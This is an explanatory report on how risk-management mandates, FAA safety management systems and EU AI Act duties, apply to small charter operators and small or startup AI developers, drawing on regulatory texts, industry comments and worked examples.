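# Risk-management duties for small, startup and open-source AI developers, with aviation's experience of small operators

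## What risk-management mandates require and how they can be lightened

A risk-management mandate is a legal duty to keep looking for and assessing one's own risks, decide how to control them, record those decisions and check later whether they worked. A technical rule instead prescribes a specific measure, such as carrying a set amount of reserve fuel or fitting a particular warning light. Aviation regulators have long imposed risk-management mandates on airlines, and since 2024 legislators in the European Union and some US states have written comparable duties for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

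Large organisations usually have departments for such work. The dispute is about the others.

A charter firm may consist of one pilot and one aircraft. The pilot flies the passengers, and also refuels, plans the route, calculates weight and balance, books the mechanic and pays the bills. *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a final rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires such a firm to have a safety management system (SMS) by 28 May 2027. Several people who commented on the draft called this impractical for a single pilot. One of their examples was the confidential reporting system, through which employees tell management about hazards without fear of reprisal, since a single pilot is both the employee and the management.

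A ten-person company that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs will need a documented risk-management process and a quality management system (QMS) under the EU's AI law. The same articles impose these duties on a multinational selling the same product. The duties apply because CV sorting is a "high-risk" use, which the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists alongside exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. They start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

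### The four components of a safety management system

The FAA requires every safety management system (SMS) to have four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. An FAA example, extended slightly, illustrates all four. Pilots at an air carrier notice that landings at one airport have become harder.

A safety policy is a written commitment by a firm's leaders that sets out the firm's safety objectives, who is accountable for them, and how staff can report a hazard without punishment. Pilots at this carrier report awkward landings only because of this policy.

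Safety risk management is the analytical part. Managers who have received several such reports work out what the hazard is, how likely it is to cause an accident and how bad the accident would be. Then they choose a control, such as a stricter wind limit for that runway, and notify the airport.

Safety assurance means checking that the control works. The managers follow the landing reports for some months, and if the complaints continue, they go back to the analysis.

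Safety promotion is training and communication: the carrier briefs all its pilots on the airport, including the ones it hires next year.

In the FAA's other example, a technician on an aircraft production line unknowingly uses a badly calibrated tool. Months later, an airline's pilots report small, repeated flight-control problems. Their managers pass the report to the manufacturer, whose staff trace the fault to the tool, correct the calibration, inspect tools more often and send maintenance instructions to the operators of every aircraft that might have the defect. Neither company could have seen the whole problem alone, which is why the FAA now also requires firms to share hazard information with the organisations they work with.

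Both stories are invented, so they illustrate how the mechanism works but not how often it catches anything. In both, several pilots notice the same thing, and someone else collects their reports and sees a pattern, which can't happen in a one-pilot firm. A lone pilot can still write down hazards, choose controls and revisit them later, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is worth much by itself.

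A safety management system (SMS) is required in addition to the technical rules and does not excuse breaking them. The FAA requires it to cover only activities that directly affect aviation safety, so a charter firm can leave out payroll and customer payments.

### Airlines, charter firms and air tours

US federal regulations group commercial aircraft operators by the kind of flying they sell. Part 121 covers the airlines. Part 135 covers commuter and on-demand operators, a very mixed group that includes charter firms, air ambulances and small cargo carriers. Section 91.147 covers businesses that sell sightseeing flights under a letter of authorization from the FAA. Part 5 contains the safety management system (SMS) requirements, which the FAA applied only to the airlines in 2015 and extended to Part 135 and section 91.147 operators in 2024.

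None of these categories is defined by size. A Part 135 certificate holder may have a fleet and a safety department, or may be the single pilot described above. "Small operator" here means a charter or air tour business with few aircraft and few staff, including a business where one person does everything.

### What AI mandates require

In the EU, the duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result and repeat this throughout the system's life. Article 17 requires a quality management system (QMS), a set of written policies and procedures covering areas such as design, testing, data, incident reporting and the division of responsibility.

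Engineers at the CV-sorting company might suspect that their software, having learned from past hiring decisions, ranks women below equally qualified men. They would measure the gap, change the training data or the scoring, and measure again before release. After release, they would monitor how the tool behaves with real applicants. An airline safety manager would recognise these steps, but the harm is different. A rejected applicant may never learn that the software was at fault, so the company can expect fewer outside reports than an airline gets from its pilots.

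Some US states, starting with California, require the largest developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose AI systems) to write and publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

Two technical terms recur in these laws and the debate over them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Legislators use training compute as a rough measure of capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its licence and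 data meet definitions of open source.

### How the EU measures company size

The EU's relief for smaller companies depends on formal size classes. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and, within them, small enterprises and microenterprises. The AI Act now uses that definition and also recognises small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME class. The Commission's ceilings for small mid-caps, as reported by the Council of the EU, are about three times those for SMEs.

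| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microenterprise | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A company must stay under the staff ceiling and at least one of the two financial ceilings. The small mid-cap figures may not stay the same across EU law. In November 2026 the European Parliament backed higher limits of under 1,000 staff and up to €200 million in turnover (European Parliament Research, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). The vote was on a separate package that the Council must still formally adopt, and the AI Act's own definition refers to the Commission's earlier text.

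The counting rules can decide the class of a company near a ceiling. Owner-managers count as staff, part-timers count as fractions and apprentices do not count. The CV-sorting company, with ten full-time people, is a small enterprise, not a microenterprise. If one of the ten worked half-time, its headcount would be 9.5 and it could qualify as micro. A company changes class only after it has been over or under a ceiling for two consecutive accounting periods, so it does not lose its status after one good year.

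Ownership matters more, because when another enterprise holds 25% or more of a company, the two normally count as "partner enterprises" and the company must add a proportional share of the other's figures to its own. Suppose a corporation with 1,000 employees buys 30% of the ten-person CV-sorting company. The company must add 300 employees to its count, which brings it to 310, and it is no longer an SME. If one enterprise has majority control of the other, the two are "linked enterprises" and the company must add the other's entire headcount. The European Commission made an exception for venture capital firms, which may hold 25% or more without this effect as long as they do not control the company. A start-up with ordinary venture funding therefore usually keeps its SME status.

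### Ways to lighten a mandate

Regulators who think the full duty is too heavy for a small organisation can lighten it in six main ways. These have quite different effects on safety, though people often call them all "proportionality".

Scaling the duty keeps it for everyone but lets small organisations meet it by simpler means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires providers to implement a QMS in proportion to their size, but still with the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. The FAA likewise describes its SMS rules as scalable. The weakness of scaling is that someone has to decide how little is enough, and a firm may not learn that it has done too little until an inspector says so.

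Regulators can lighten a mandate by removing individual requirements. The FAA did this for one-pilot firms, dropping the provisions on employee reporting, internal communication and naming various managers. The relief covers only a pilot who alone performs every function needed for safe operation, so one who hires someone to refuel and handle the aircraft would seem to lose it.

A mandate can exempt a class of organisations or releases. Commenters asked the FAA to exempt air tour operators with fewer than 100 flights a year or fewer than five employees, but it refused. EU legislators have granted a modest exemption to people who publish software components under a free and open-source licence. A company that supplies a component for someone else's high-risk AI system must normally agree in writing to provide information and technical help, but these publishers don't have to unless the component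 is a general-purpose AI model.

A threshold is a level of staff, revenue, training compute or cost above which a duty begins. An organisation below it is in effect exempt. Thresholds offer certainty, because a developer can usually tell which side it is on. But companies may prefer to stay below a threshold to avoid the added duties. The European Commission's *SME definition* describes a "cliff-edge" at which growing firms meet a sudden increase in obligations, and gives this as its reason for creating the small mid-cap class, which splits the increase into two smaller ones.

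Delay is the simplest of the six ways to lighten a mandate. The FAA gave existing charter and air tour operators 36 months to comply, instead of the 24 it had proposed. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI for companies of every size, partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Extra time spreads out the cost of setting up a risk-management system but doesn't reduce the yearly cost of running it.

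Finally, regulators can keep the duty unchanged and provide shared resources to help companies meet it. The US government funds the Web-Based Analytical Technology platform, software with modules for every part of a safety management system (SMS). Basic access is free. In the EU, small companies are to get a simplified documentation form and priority access to any regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for developing and testing systems before sale) that the EU's AI Office sets up. European Parliament Research notes that a European standard for AI quality management appeared in October 2026, which means a company doesn't have to work out its own interpretation of Article 17.

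In practice, regulators combine these approaches. The one-pilot firm gets scaled duties, fewer clauses, an extra year to comply and free software, but it is not exempt.

### Why size is a poor guide to danger

All the size-based tools are based on the assumption that small organisations pose less risk, or at least little risk in total. This is only partly true in aviation. A firm with one small aircraft cannot kill as many people in a crash as an airline can, but its small size does not make its passengers any safer. The FAA refused to exempt small operators because people who pay for a flight expect safe carriage whether the operator employs one pilot or many.

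The assumption that small operators can harm fewer people is weaker in AI, because software has no equivalent of an aircraft's seats to limit how many people it reaches. Ten people can sell a CV-sorting tool to hundreds of employers, and a fault in it then affects every applicant to all of them. A small team that releases an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. Large companies, on the other hand, run a great deal of AI that could do little harm. Headcount and turnover indicate how much paperwork an organisation can handle, which is relevant, but they do not measure what its product can do. Training compute is a closer measure but still a proxy. This has led to interest in capability triggers, which are rules that impose a duty when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whatever the size of its developer.

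The positions differ on three questions. The first is how much compliance costs, and especially how much of that cost is fixed. If a ten-person company needs nearly the same documents as a thousand-person one, scaling the duties to company size gives little relief, and the case for exemption is stronger. The second is whether a management system makes a small organisation safer at all, or whether its benefits depend on the many reviewers and separate roles that only a larger organisation has. The third is whether thresholds leave capable small developers with no duties. People who expect dangerous capabilities to stay with a few very large companies can accept a high threshold that exempts everyone else, but people who expect those capabilities to become cheap cannot.

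## The case for giving every operator a safety management system scaled to its size

The FAA requires even a small charter or air tour business to have a safety management system (SMS), though the business may keep it in a notebook. Regulators have traditionally waited for accidents, worked out the causes and written rules to prevent a repeat. The FAA now wants operators to look for problems beforehand, and considers them best placed to do so because they are "closest to the hazards" and know most about their own operations. A pilot who flies through the same canyon several times a day, for example, will notice a new obstacle there long before a regulator does.

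This argument is arguably stronger for small operators, because the person who sees a hazard may also have the authority to fix it. In a charter firm with three employees, that person may own the company, whereas an airline pilot's report may pass through several people before it reaches someone who can change a route.

The FAA's other reason is equal protection for passengers. Someone who buys a sightseeing trip can't inspect the maintenance records or find out how the company decides when to cancel for weather. If small firms were exempt, their customers would be less protected and have no way of knowing it. But the FAA applies this principle only in part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, has also recommended SMSs for parachute-jump flights, rides in historic aircraft and sightseeing balloon trips, according to Informa Markets'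 *Smaller operators contemplate the costs of the FAA’s proposed Safety Management System*. The FAA left such flights out of its 2024 rule, saying it would first have to establish a safety justification for including them.

The NTSB supported the measures in the 2023 draft rule. According to the FAA's summary of its comments, the NTSB argued that no alternative would achieve the same safety objectives. It also thought the framework was flexible enough for small operators because the draft did not prescribe particular methods.

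### From airlines to air tours

Extending the requirement to small firms took 15 years. In 2009 the FAA asked the public whether airlines, charter operators, repair stations, flight schools and manufacturers should need a safety management system. Congress then ordered a rule for airlines, and the agency set the other groups aside to meet the deadline. It issued the airline rule in 2015, and by 2018 every airline had an FAA-accepted system.

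The NTSB, which investigates accidents, recommended SMSs for charter operators in 2016 and for air tour operators in 2019. By June 2022 it had repeated the charter recommendation seven times, according to the trade publication AIN's *NTSB's Graham Urges Collaboration on Small Operator SMS* (2022).

The April 2024 rule covers about 1,848 Part 135 operators, a group that includes charter firms, and some 700 air tour operators. Of the Part 135 operators, 59% have fewer than ten employees. *Comments of the National Air Transportation Association* (2023), an industry submission on the draft rule, cites FAA data showing that more than half have only one or two aircraft. Most organisations under the rule are therefore small, so its success depends heavily on whether safety management systems can be scaled to their size.

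The FAA had run a voluntary SMS programme for years, but in October 2023 only 45 Part 135 operators were taking part, about 2% of the total. Other operators used private schemes, so the real share with some kind of SMS was higher. Supporters of a mandate can point to the figure as evidence that voluntary adoption doesn't reach small firms. But it also weakens the argument from knowledge, because if operators understand their own hazards best, their reluctance is some evidence that an SMS is worth little to them. The regulators' best reply is that an owner who goes without an SMS saves the whole cost, while the passengers bear much of the risk.

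### How the law scales the duty

Part 5 lists the processes that an SMS must contain and leaves the methods largely open. Section 5.5(a) adds that the system must be appropriate to the "size, scope, and complexity" of the organisation. In 2023 the FAA proposed deleting this wording because it considered all of Part 5 scalable already, but it kept the wording after several commenters, including Canada's aviation regulator, objected.

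An operator can scale its methods to its size but can't set aside any section of Part 5, according to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), the advisory circular that accompanies the rule. Part 5 itself makes exceptions for certain lone pilots. A firm with three employees must still have a process for analysing hazards, but it can be a page of questions in a binder. The FAA accepts notebooks, whiteboards, email and spreadsheets where a large airline might need databases.

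Appendix G of the circular goes through Part 5 clause by clause, with suggestions for small firms. Many are things a competent owner already does. The FAA points out that comparing the log of postponed repairs with parts receipts is a form of audit, and that regularly reading the dispatch logs and crew duty records is a form of monitoring. The confidential reporting system can be a suggestion box. Elsewhere in the circular, the FAA says a small firm's emergency plan might be a checklist of whom to call and what to tell them, with an up-to-date contact list.

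Regulators' main reply to complaints about the burden is that a well-run small firm already has much of a safety management system, and that it now needs to write its practices down, carry them out at set intervals and follow up on what it finds.

Some clauses are harder to scale down for small firms. A firm with few flights has few incidents, so its own records may show no reliable trend. The FAA acknowledges this and advises small firms to add data from trade associations, regulators and safety boards. Another clause requires firms to investigate incidents. The agency thinks a one-person business can manage this, because the owner knows exactly how it operates and should reach sound conclusions if they stay objective. That is a lot to expect of someone investigating their own mistake. The circular also mentions hiring an outside investigator, but that would cost money.

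An existing operator doesn't need the FAA to approve its safety management system in advance. Under the agency's one-page guide, *Safety Management System*, the operator compares its current practice with Part 5, designs the missing processes, trains its staff and sends the FAA a declaration of compliance. Inspectors start to assess how the system performs only after that. Commenters on the draft rule feared that inspectors would disagree about how much is enough for a small firm. The FAA answered that it was training inspectors and had updated their guidance.

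### The unmarked power line

The FAA illustrates a scaled system with an imaginary air tour company that has two helicopters and four pilots and flies within 25 nautical miles of its home airport. Its one-page safety policy has the line "If you see something unsafe, say something" in bold at the bottom. The owner has signed the policy and posted it in the office.

After a flight, one of the pilots reports that a new power line without visibility markers crosses a canyon on the tour route. Under Part 5, this report starts the risk management process.

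The operator looks up the line's position and height relative to the flight path, and phones the power company. The line is half an inch thick. Markers are due, but the power company can't give a date because of manufacturing delays. The operator records all this in the notebook, which can also hold its written procedure for this kind of analysis.

Next, the company judges the risk. Hitting the line would be catastrophic, and the company rates the likelihood as high because the tour route passes through that spot. It then looks up this combination in a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, and finds that the risk is unacceptable and needs a control.

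The control is a change of route. The owner talks to the other employees or other operators to decide whether this reduces the risk enough, and keeps a note of the conversation. Afterwards the company checks that the change is working by tracking flight paths or auditing the new procedure. It also gives each pilot a memo about the line and the new route at check-in, and perhaps sends an email before the flight.

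Any sensible owner would have changed the route without a risk matrix, and the FAA calls this risk assessment easy. The system is more useful for the routine steps. The three pilots who never saw the line learn about it, someone checks that all four are flying the new route, and a pilot who joins next year can find out why the tours take a detour. This takes a few phone calls and perhaps a page of notes. The case is invented, so it can't show that firms with such systems have fewer accidents, but it shows that a company of this size could carry out every step.

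The tour company example also shows a limit in the duty to share hazard information. Part 5 requires an operator to notify an organisation only if it could address the hazard and contributes to the safety of the operator's service. Competitors don't normally qualify. In another example, the FAA says an air ambulance company with a faulty terrain-warning unit need not tell other operators that use the same model. By that reasoning, the tour company has no duty to warn a rival that flies through the same canyon, even though the rival's pilots are in as much danger as its own.

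### What very small firms can leave out

Aviation authorities also work on this problem together through the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG). Its guide for firms, *SMS for Small Organizations* (2015), is more definite than the FAA about what a firm can do without. It calls an organisation with fewer than five staff "very small" and one with five to twenty "small". The contacts listed in the companion guide for regulators, also titled *SMS for Small Organizations* (2021), include officials from the EU, US, Canadian, Brazilian and Australian authorities.

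| Element | Very small: fewer than 5 staff | Small: 5 to 20 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the SMS | The head of the firm may do it | Preferably a designated person, who may need training |
| Reporting policy | No separate policy if everyone is closely involved and feels free to report | A written policy, possibly within the safety policy |
| Hazard reports | Word of mouth is enough if someone writes the report down | A reporting form |
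| Risk matrix | May be unnecessary | Part of the sample procedure |
| Staff training | Read the manual and sign for it | Training, reading the manual, or both |

Firms in both classes keep a hazard log and records of what they did, and review the whole system about once a year. SM ICG offers a two-page sample manual for a business of one or two people. The manual's hazard log has four columns: the issue, what could happen, what the firm is doing about it, and who will do it by when.

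The sample procedure for the larger class scores risks with a matrix that multiplies severity by likelihood. Severity is 1 for a negligible event, 3 for a serious incident and 5 for a fatal accident. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (likely). A score of 9 or more is unacceptable, 3 to 6 requires review, and 1 or 2 is acceptable. On the old route, the power line scores 5 × 3 = 15. On the new one, a collision would be just as deadly but unlikely, so the score falls to 5 × 1 = 5. That still requires review, so the head of the firm must consider reducing the risk further and, if that isn't practical, must personally accept what remains.

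How elaborate the system should be depends on the operation's complexity as well as its headcount. SM ICG's signs of complexity include mountainous or offshore flying, emergency medical work, several aircraft types, several bases and extensive use of contractors. The FAA's tour company would be very small if its owner is one of the four pilots and it has no other staff, but it flies through canyons. The Australian guide *SMS for small, non-complex organisations* counts only employees in safety-sensitive jobs. An organisation with ten or fewer of them is automatically small and non-complex, and one with up to twenty may be if it meets the other criteria.

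The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, asked the FAA to include criteria like SM ICG's in the American rule. The FAA refused because it wanted to leave room for different ways of scaling, and it discussed the criteria in its circular instead. With fixed classes, small firms would have known more clearly what they had to do. But classes based only on headcount would put a four-person air ambulance service in the mountains in the class with the lightest requirements, and taking complexity into account as well would again require someone's judgement.

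### What the accident investigators found missing

The NTSB wanted the rule to cover small operators but doubted that they knew what to do. AIN's *Landsberg Sees Pitfalls in Applying SMS to Small Ops* (2021) reported that the board's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, worried that existing guidance and regulations might not suit small operators, especially single-pilot ones. In May 2022, at its meeting on a 2019 air tour helicopter crash near Kekaha, Hawaii, the board formally recommended that the FAA write guidance on scaling safety management systems for small operators. According to AIN, it asked for methods and techniques, with specific examples from several sectors, including air tours.

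The NTSB commented that the scaling provisions in the draft rule of January 2023 did not appear to follow the recommendation, and that more explicit guidance would help both operators and inspectors. The NTSB suggested that the FAA draw on the FAA's voluntary programme to compile an inventory of the methods that operators of different sizes already used. In an interview with the NBAA, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, welcomed the extension to all Part 135 operators but wanted more detailed guidance so that smaller ones could "right size" their systems.

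Some operators were less worried and found an SMS manageable, according to Aviation Week's *SMS Systems Are Manageable, Speakers Say*, which covered a webinar on the draft with speakers from small and medium-sized companies. They had been invited to speak at an event that an NTSB member moderated, so they probably weren't typical of firms that had never tried an SMS.

These criticisms all came before the final rule and before Appendix G, which the FAA published in May 2024. The agency has since met part of the request. The power-line story is an air tour example, and the appendix suggests methods clause by clause. Its sample scenarios are less helpful to the smallest firms. They all follow a fictional company, Flyslow Aviation, whose main problem is a tool room that issues uncalibrated tools to technicians. The FAA has Flyslow review its flight operations, maintenance, dispatch and training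 departments, check the tools at the start of each shift and bring in employee representatives to help find a solution. An owner with one aircraft and a contract mechanic will recognise little of this. The whole circular is 130 pages long (AIN, 2024), which is a lot to read for an owner trying to find out the minimum paperwork needed.

### What a five-person AI company could copy

The argument about equal protection carries over to AI easily. A faulty program that rejects an applicant harms that person just as much when its developer has only five employees.

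Some steps of the power-line example carry over to AI better than others. Suppose a company of five sells CV-sorting software, and a recruiter at one of its customers reports that applicants who took time off to raise children keep ending up near the bottom of the list. Without a safety department, the company can record this in a four-column hazard log the same day, name someone to look into it, decide on a change, test the result and tell all five employees. Standards bodies already think scaled management is workable for ordinary software. ISO/IEC (2025) published management guidelines for organisations of up to 25 people that develop it.

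Checking whether a control works may even be easier for a small AI developer than for a small aviation business. The tour company has too few flights to learn much from its own statistics. A five-person developer can sell software that ranks thousands of CVs a day, and if it keeps the records, it can measure a problem that a small aviation operator would have to guess at. It can also rerun the same test automatically after every update.

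The analysis is harder because the hazard in the FAA's example is easy to describe. The power line has a known position and height, and an owner who can be contacted. The CV company must first find out whether the pattern is real, and for that it may need personal information about applicants that it doesn't hold. If its product runs on another company's model, the cause may lie in training data that none of the five has seen. In that case the firm with the legal duty isn't the one closest to the hazard, which weakens the regulators' main argument. The company can still fill in a risk matrix, but its numbers will be rougher guesses than those for a power line.

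The example also assumes that the operator knows in advance where and how it will operate. The tour pilots fly a set course, so they can go round the canyon. But customers may use the CV software for jobs and in countries that its makers never considered, and retraining the model to correct one ranking can disturb others. The company would have to treat every substantial change as a possible source of new hazards and test far more than the fault it set out to fix. A developer of general-purpose models can hardly set out their uses in advance, because people use them for almost anything.

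Finally, the tour company is a licensed business. Its pilots hold certificates, its helicopters meet design and maintenance standards, and its SMS adds to these rules. The people who build a CV-sorting program need no equivalent of a pilot's licence, and the technical standards for their work are newer and less extensive. A management system therefore has to cover more in an AI company than in an air tour company, which is a reason to require one. It is also harder to judge whether the AI company's system is "appropriate to size". An aviation inspector can compare the tour company's notebook with decades of established practice in flying helicopters, but an inspector at the AI company would have much less to compare its hazard log with.

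## The case that the duties do not fit small operators and startups

The main objection to scaling is that some duties can't be scaled down to one person. A small firm can keep its records in a notebook instead of a database, but several duties in Part 5 assume that people hold different roles, such as an employee who reports to a manager, a manager who disciplines a subordinate, or an executive who delegates authority. These duties have no meaning when one person fills every role. In a firm of two or three people they have some meaning, but may not work as the regulators intended.

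The National Business Aviation Association made this case clause by clause in its comments on the FAA's draft rule (NBAA, 2023). It objected that the FAA was prescribing one system both for an airline with 130,000 employees and for a lone pilot who flies fishing parties to sandbars in Montana. By its count, more than 800 of the almost 2,000 Part 135 certificate holders were single-pilot firms or held one of the other limited kinds of certificate. The association had an interest in lighter duties, because its more than 11,000 members, who own, operate or maintain business aircraft, include charter companies that would have to comply. But it did not oppose safety management, and since 1999 it had worked with sister organisations on IS-BAO, a voluntary standard for business aircraft operators.

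### Duties that need more than one person

NBAA asked how the confidential reporting system could work in a firm of one or two people. An owner with only one employee would know who wrote any note left in the suggestion box. NATA, which represents nearly 3,700 aviation business locations, told the FAA that confidential reporting becomes unachievable as a business gets smaller.

The FAA dropped the requirement for certain lone pilots but kept it for everyone else. It admitted that complete confidentiality may be impossible in a small firm, but said a firm of any size can still adopt a written policy on confidentiality and against reprisals. It also confirmed that operators may use anonymous reports, as NBAA had wanted. This answers only half of the objection, because a promise of confidentiality is worth very little to the only employee of a small firm, though a promise not to punish is worth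 at least as much to that employee as to an airline pilot.

Part 5 also requires firms to have a disciplinary policy that defines unacceptable behaviour and sets out when it will lead to discipline. NBAA asked what a one-person firm could add to the aviation regulations that its pilot must already obey, and how the pilot would discipline an "employee set of one". The FAA dropped this duty for lone pilots too. The policy becomes useful once an owner hires a second pilot, and NBAA accepted that it might suit larger firms.

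NBAA objected to the content of the code of ethics as well as to its application to small operators. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required certain aircraft manufacturers to have a code stating that safety is their highest priority, and the FAA extended this to every organisation under Part 5. NBAA replied that a company's first priority is to stay in business while controlling its risks, because the business funds its safety measures. The FAA refused to change the wording or to limit the duty to manufacturers, so even a lone pilot must have a code that applies to "all employees". Writing the code takes only a few minutes, but it probably has little benefit.

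### Analysis, contractors and records

Small firms can comply with other clauses, but the objectors think doing so creates paperwork without making anyone safer. Part 5 requires a firm to analyse the system in which a hazard arises before assessing the hazard. For the unmarked power line, the firm would have to analyse the route, the helicopters, the pilots and the power company. NBAA thought such an analysis was useful when a firm first sets up its SMS, but that documenting a new one for every hazard was unrealistic for small firms.

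The FAA's draft would also have required every operator to write and maintain a description of its whole organisation, including the outside parties it deals with. Canada's regulator warned that this might burden small operators without making them safer. The FAA dropped the requirement for operators of all sizes because their existing authorisation papers already contain the information. It kept the analysis for each hazard, but said that firms can choose their own method and need to cover only the area where the hazard was found. A few sentences in the notebook should be enough for the power line. NBAA's worry is reasonable only if inspectors expect more than that.

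The dispute about outside contractors was partly about what the draft meant. A charter firm may land at a different airport every day and buy fuel from whichever company sells it there. The draft required operators to consider their "interfaces" with such companies. NBAA took this to mean that a small firm would have to assess each one, and suggested a cheaper control in which a pilot or trained crew member watches the fuelling, or checks the fuel and looks for damage before take-off. The FAA kept the clause but answered that operators only have to consider outside companies, not make them take part in the analysis. On that reading, NBAA's fuelling policy would seem to comply.

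NBAA also said that an on-demand operator can't coordinate its emergency plan with the fire and rescue services of every airport it might use. The FAA replied that the plan is mainly meant to guide the firm's own decisions in an emergency, and that the firm doesn't necessarily need a separate one for each airport.

The two sides were further apart on records of safety communications, which Part 5 requires firms to keep for 24 months. NBAA accepted that records of risk decisions are useful to the firm, but saw no value to the firm in records of communications. NATA pointed out that people in small businesses mostly just talk to each other. The FAA kept the requirement, arguing that the records are objective evidence of compliance, and allowed firms to keep them on paper. Canada's regulator, which had sided with small operators over the system description, thought 24 months might be too short.

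The objectors have a good argument here. If a pilot mentions a hazard over coffee and the owner enters it in the hazard log, a second note about the conversation mainly helps the inspector. The duty makes more sense when the owner has to inform the pilots. An owner who has changed a route needs to know that every pilot has heard about it, and a signed memo shows this.

### The owner who flies every trip

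Bruce Adams has run a charter and air tour business in Santa Fe, New Mexico, since 1974. He owns and manages it, flies its two single-engine aircraft and is a qualified mechanic. His 18-page letter to the FAA, Southwest Safaris (2023), contains 24 objections to the draft.

Adams thought the FAA had overlooked the difference between a single-person business, where one individual makes every decision, and what it calls a "single-pilot operator", which may have several owners and managers who may work far from the pilot. He argued that "scalability" is meaningless for a single-person business, because even a simplified system would have the individual assure himself of his own commitment to safety and brief himself on what he already knows. He also noted that Part 135 already excuses such operators from writing an operations manual, which he took as evidence that the FAA knew one size did not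 fit all.

Adams already had his own system. Southwest Safaris kept four spreadsheets for each aircraft, covering inspections, recurring maintenance, the age of major components and mandatory safety repairs. A whiteboard in the hangar listed what was due next, and sticky notes on the instrument panel reminded him of anything special about the next day's flight. He feared that formal paperwork would distract him from flying, or tempt him to protect himself from blame on paper when he should be making a quick decision.

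Adams's best argument is about incentives. The owner is on board every flight and would die with the passengers in a crash. He wrote that such an owner will not risk a $1.5 million aircraft in marginal weather for a $1,500 fare, but an employed pilot might, to earn a pay cheque or keep up with colleagues.

The letter also contains evidence for the other side. Adams had studied a fatal air tour crash in Alaska in 2015, listed 20 issues that could have prevented it if addressed, and used the list to avoid the same problems himself. This is hazard analysis, and it suggests that for him the FAA's system would largely mean writing down what he already does. He also believed that most accidents to single-pilot operators happen because pilots overrate their skill or make one exception to the rules. If he is right, having their own lives at stake doesn't reliably make pilots careful. Adams thought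 no management system would cure this attitude, and wanted FAA inspectors to visit small operators and talk to them instead.

The FAA largely adopted Adams's distinction, though it did not exempt people like him. The final rule gives relief only to operators where one person does everything, so a firm with one pilot and a separate manager doesn't qualify.

### Prices, time and inspectors

The FAA suggested in its draft that small firms would probably pass their costs on to customers, but Adams said Southwest Safaris had no room to raise its fares. LifeFlight of Maine, a small air ambulance operator, told the FAA that neither the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid nor private insurers account for the cost of an SMS when they set their payments for flights. The FAA acknowledged that this could reduce an operator's profits or services, but it kept the duty and pointed to the extra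 year it was allowing for compliance. The extra year does little to help operators with a yearly cost that insurers won't cover.

Small operators also feared they would have to hire more staff. At an industry webinar reported by Informa Markets, the head of a firm with a chief pilot and four or five other pilots asked whether he would need a compliance officer, whose salary he couldn't pay. The FAA had said in the draft that it did not expect small organisations to need more staff to manage risk. NBAA answered that firms had needed extra full-time staff or outside contractors under other countries' rules.

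The objectors got part of what they wanted on timing. Almost a quarter of members surveyed by NBAA said they would need between 24 months and more than four years to set up an SMS. NBAA warned that a rushed deadline would lead to "binders on the shelf", and NATA asked for at least five years for small carriers. The FAA granted an extra year but refused to phase in the duties, though several groups had argued that phases would let operators consult the agency before it started to judge them. The FAA also removed a draft sentence that would have made every flight by an operator without a compliant SMS a new violation.

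Several commenters doubted that the FAA had enough inspectors. NBAA added that inspectors already disagree about matters far more objective than whether a safety system suits a firm's size. It suggested that the FAA accept accreditation under industry standards such as IS-BAO, approve vendors' ready-made systems in advance, or appoint private experts to do some of the oversight. NBAA was not neutral, since it had helped start IS-BAO, and almost 80% of the members who answered its survey and had an SMS were accredited under that standard. Still, any of these changes would have saved inspectors' time.

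The FAA rejected all of them. An operator with an accredited system may reuse parts of that system, but must still show that it meets every applicable requirement of Part 5. The agency cited its inspectors' training but did not mention hiring more inspectors. NATA supported SMS for all operators in its *Member Update* (2024), published the same day as the rule, but was still concerned about training and resources for inspectors and the industry.

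### What the FAA removed for lone pilots

The FAA restored the wording on scaling and added section 5.9(e), its largest concession to the smallest firms. The section exempts a pilot who does everything alone from 13 provisions. The FAA text covers five kinds of duty.

| Kind of duty | What a qualifying lone pilot may leave out |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting and discipline | The employee reporting policy, the confidential reporting system and the disciplinary policy |
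| Management roles | Defining the safety accountability of managers and employees, stating which managers may accept a risk, and appointing managers to run the SMS |
| Internal communication | Communicating the safety policy within the firm and maintaining a means of sharing safety information |
| Emergencies | Delegating emergency authority and assigning employees' emergency duties |
| Records | Keeping safety communications and hazard notices for 24 months |

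The lone pilot must still do most of the work, including setting safety objectives, signing a safety policy, analysing hazards, choosing controls, auditing the operation, investigating incidents and keeping the results of this monitoring for five years. If the firm needs an emergency plan, the pilot must still coordinate it with other organisations' plans, a requirement NBAA had called unrealistic. The pilot must also warn outside organisations that could deal with a hazard, but needn't record the warning.

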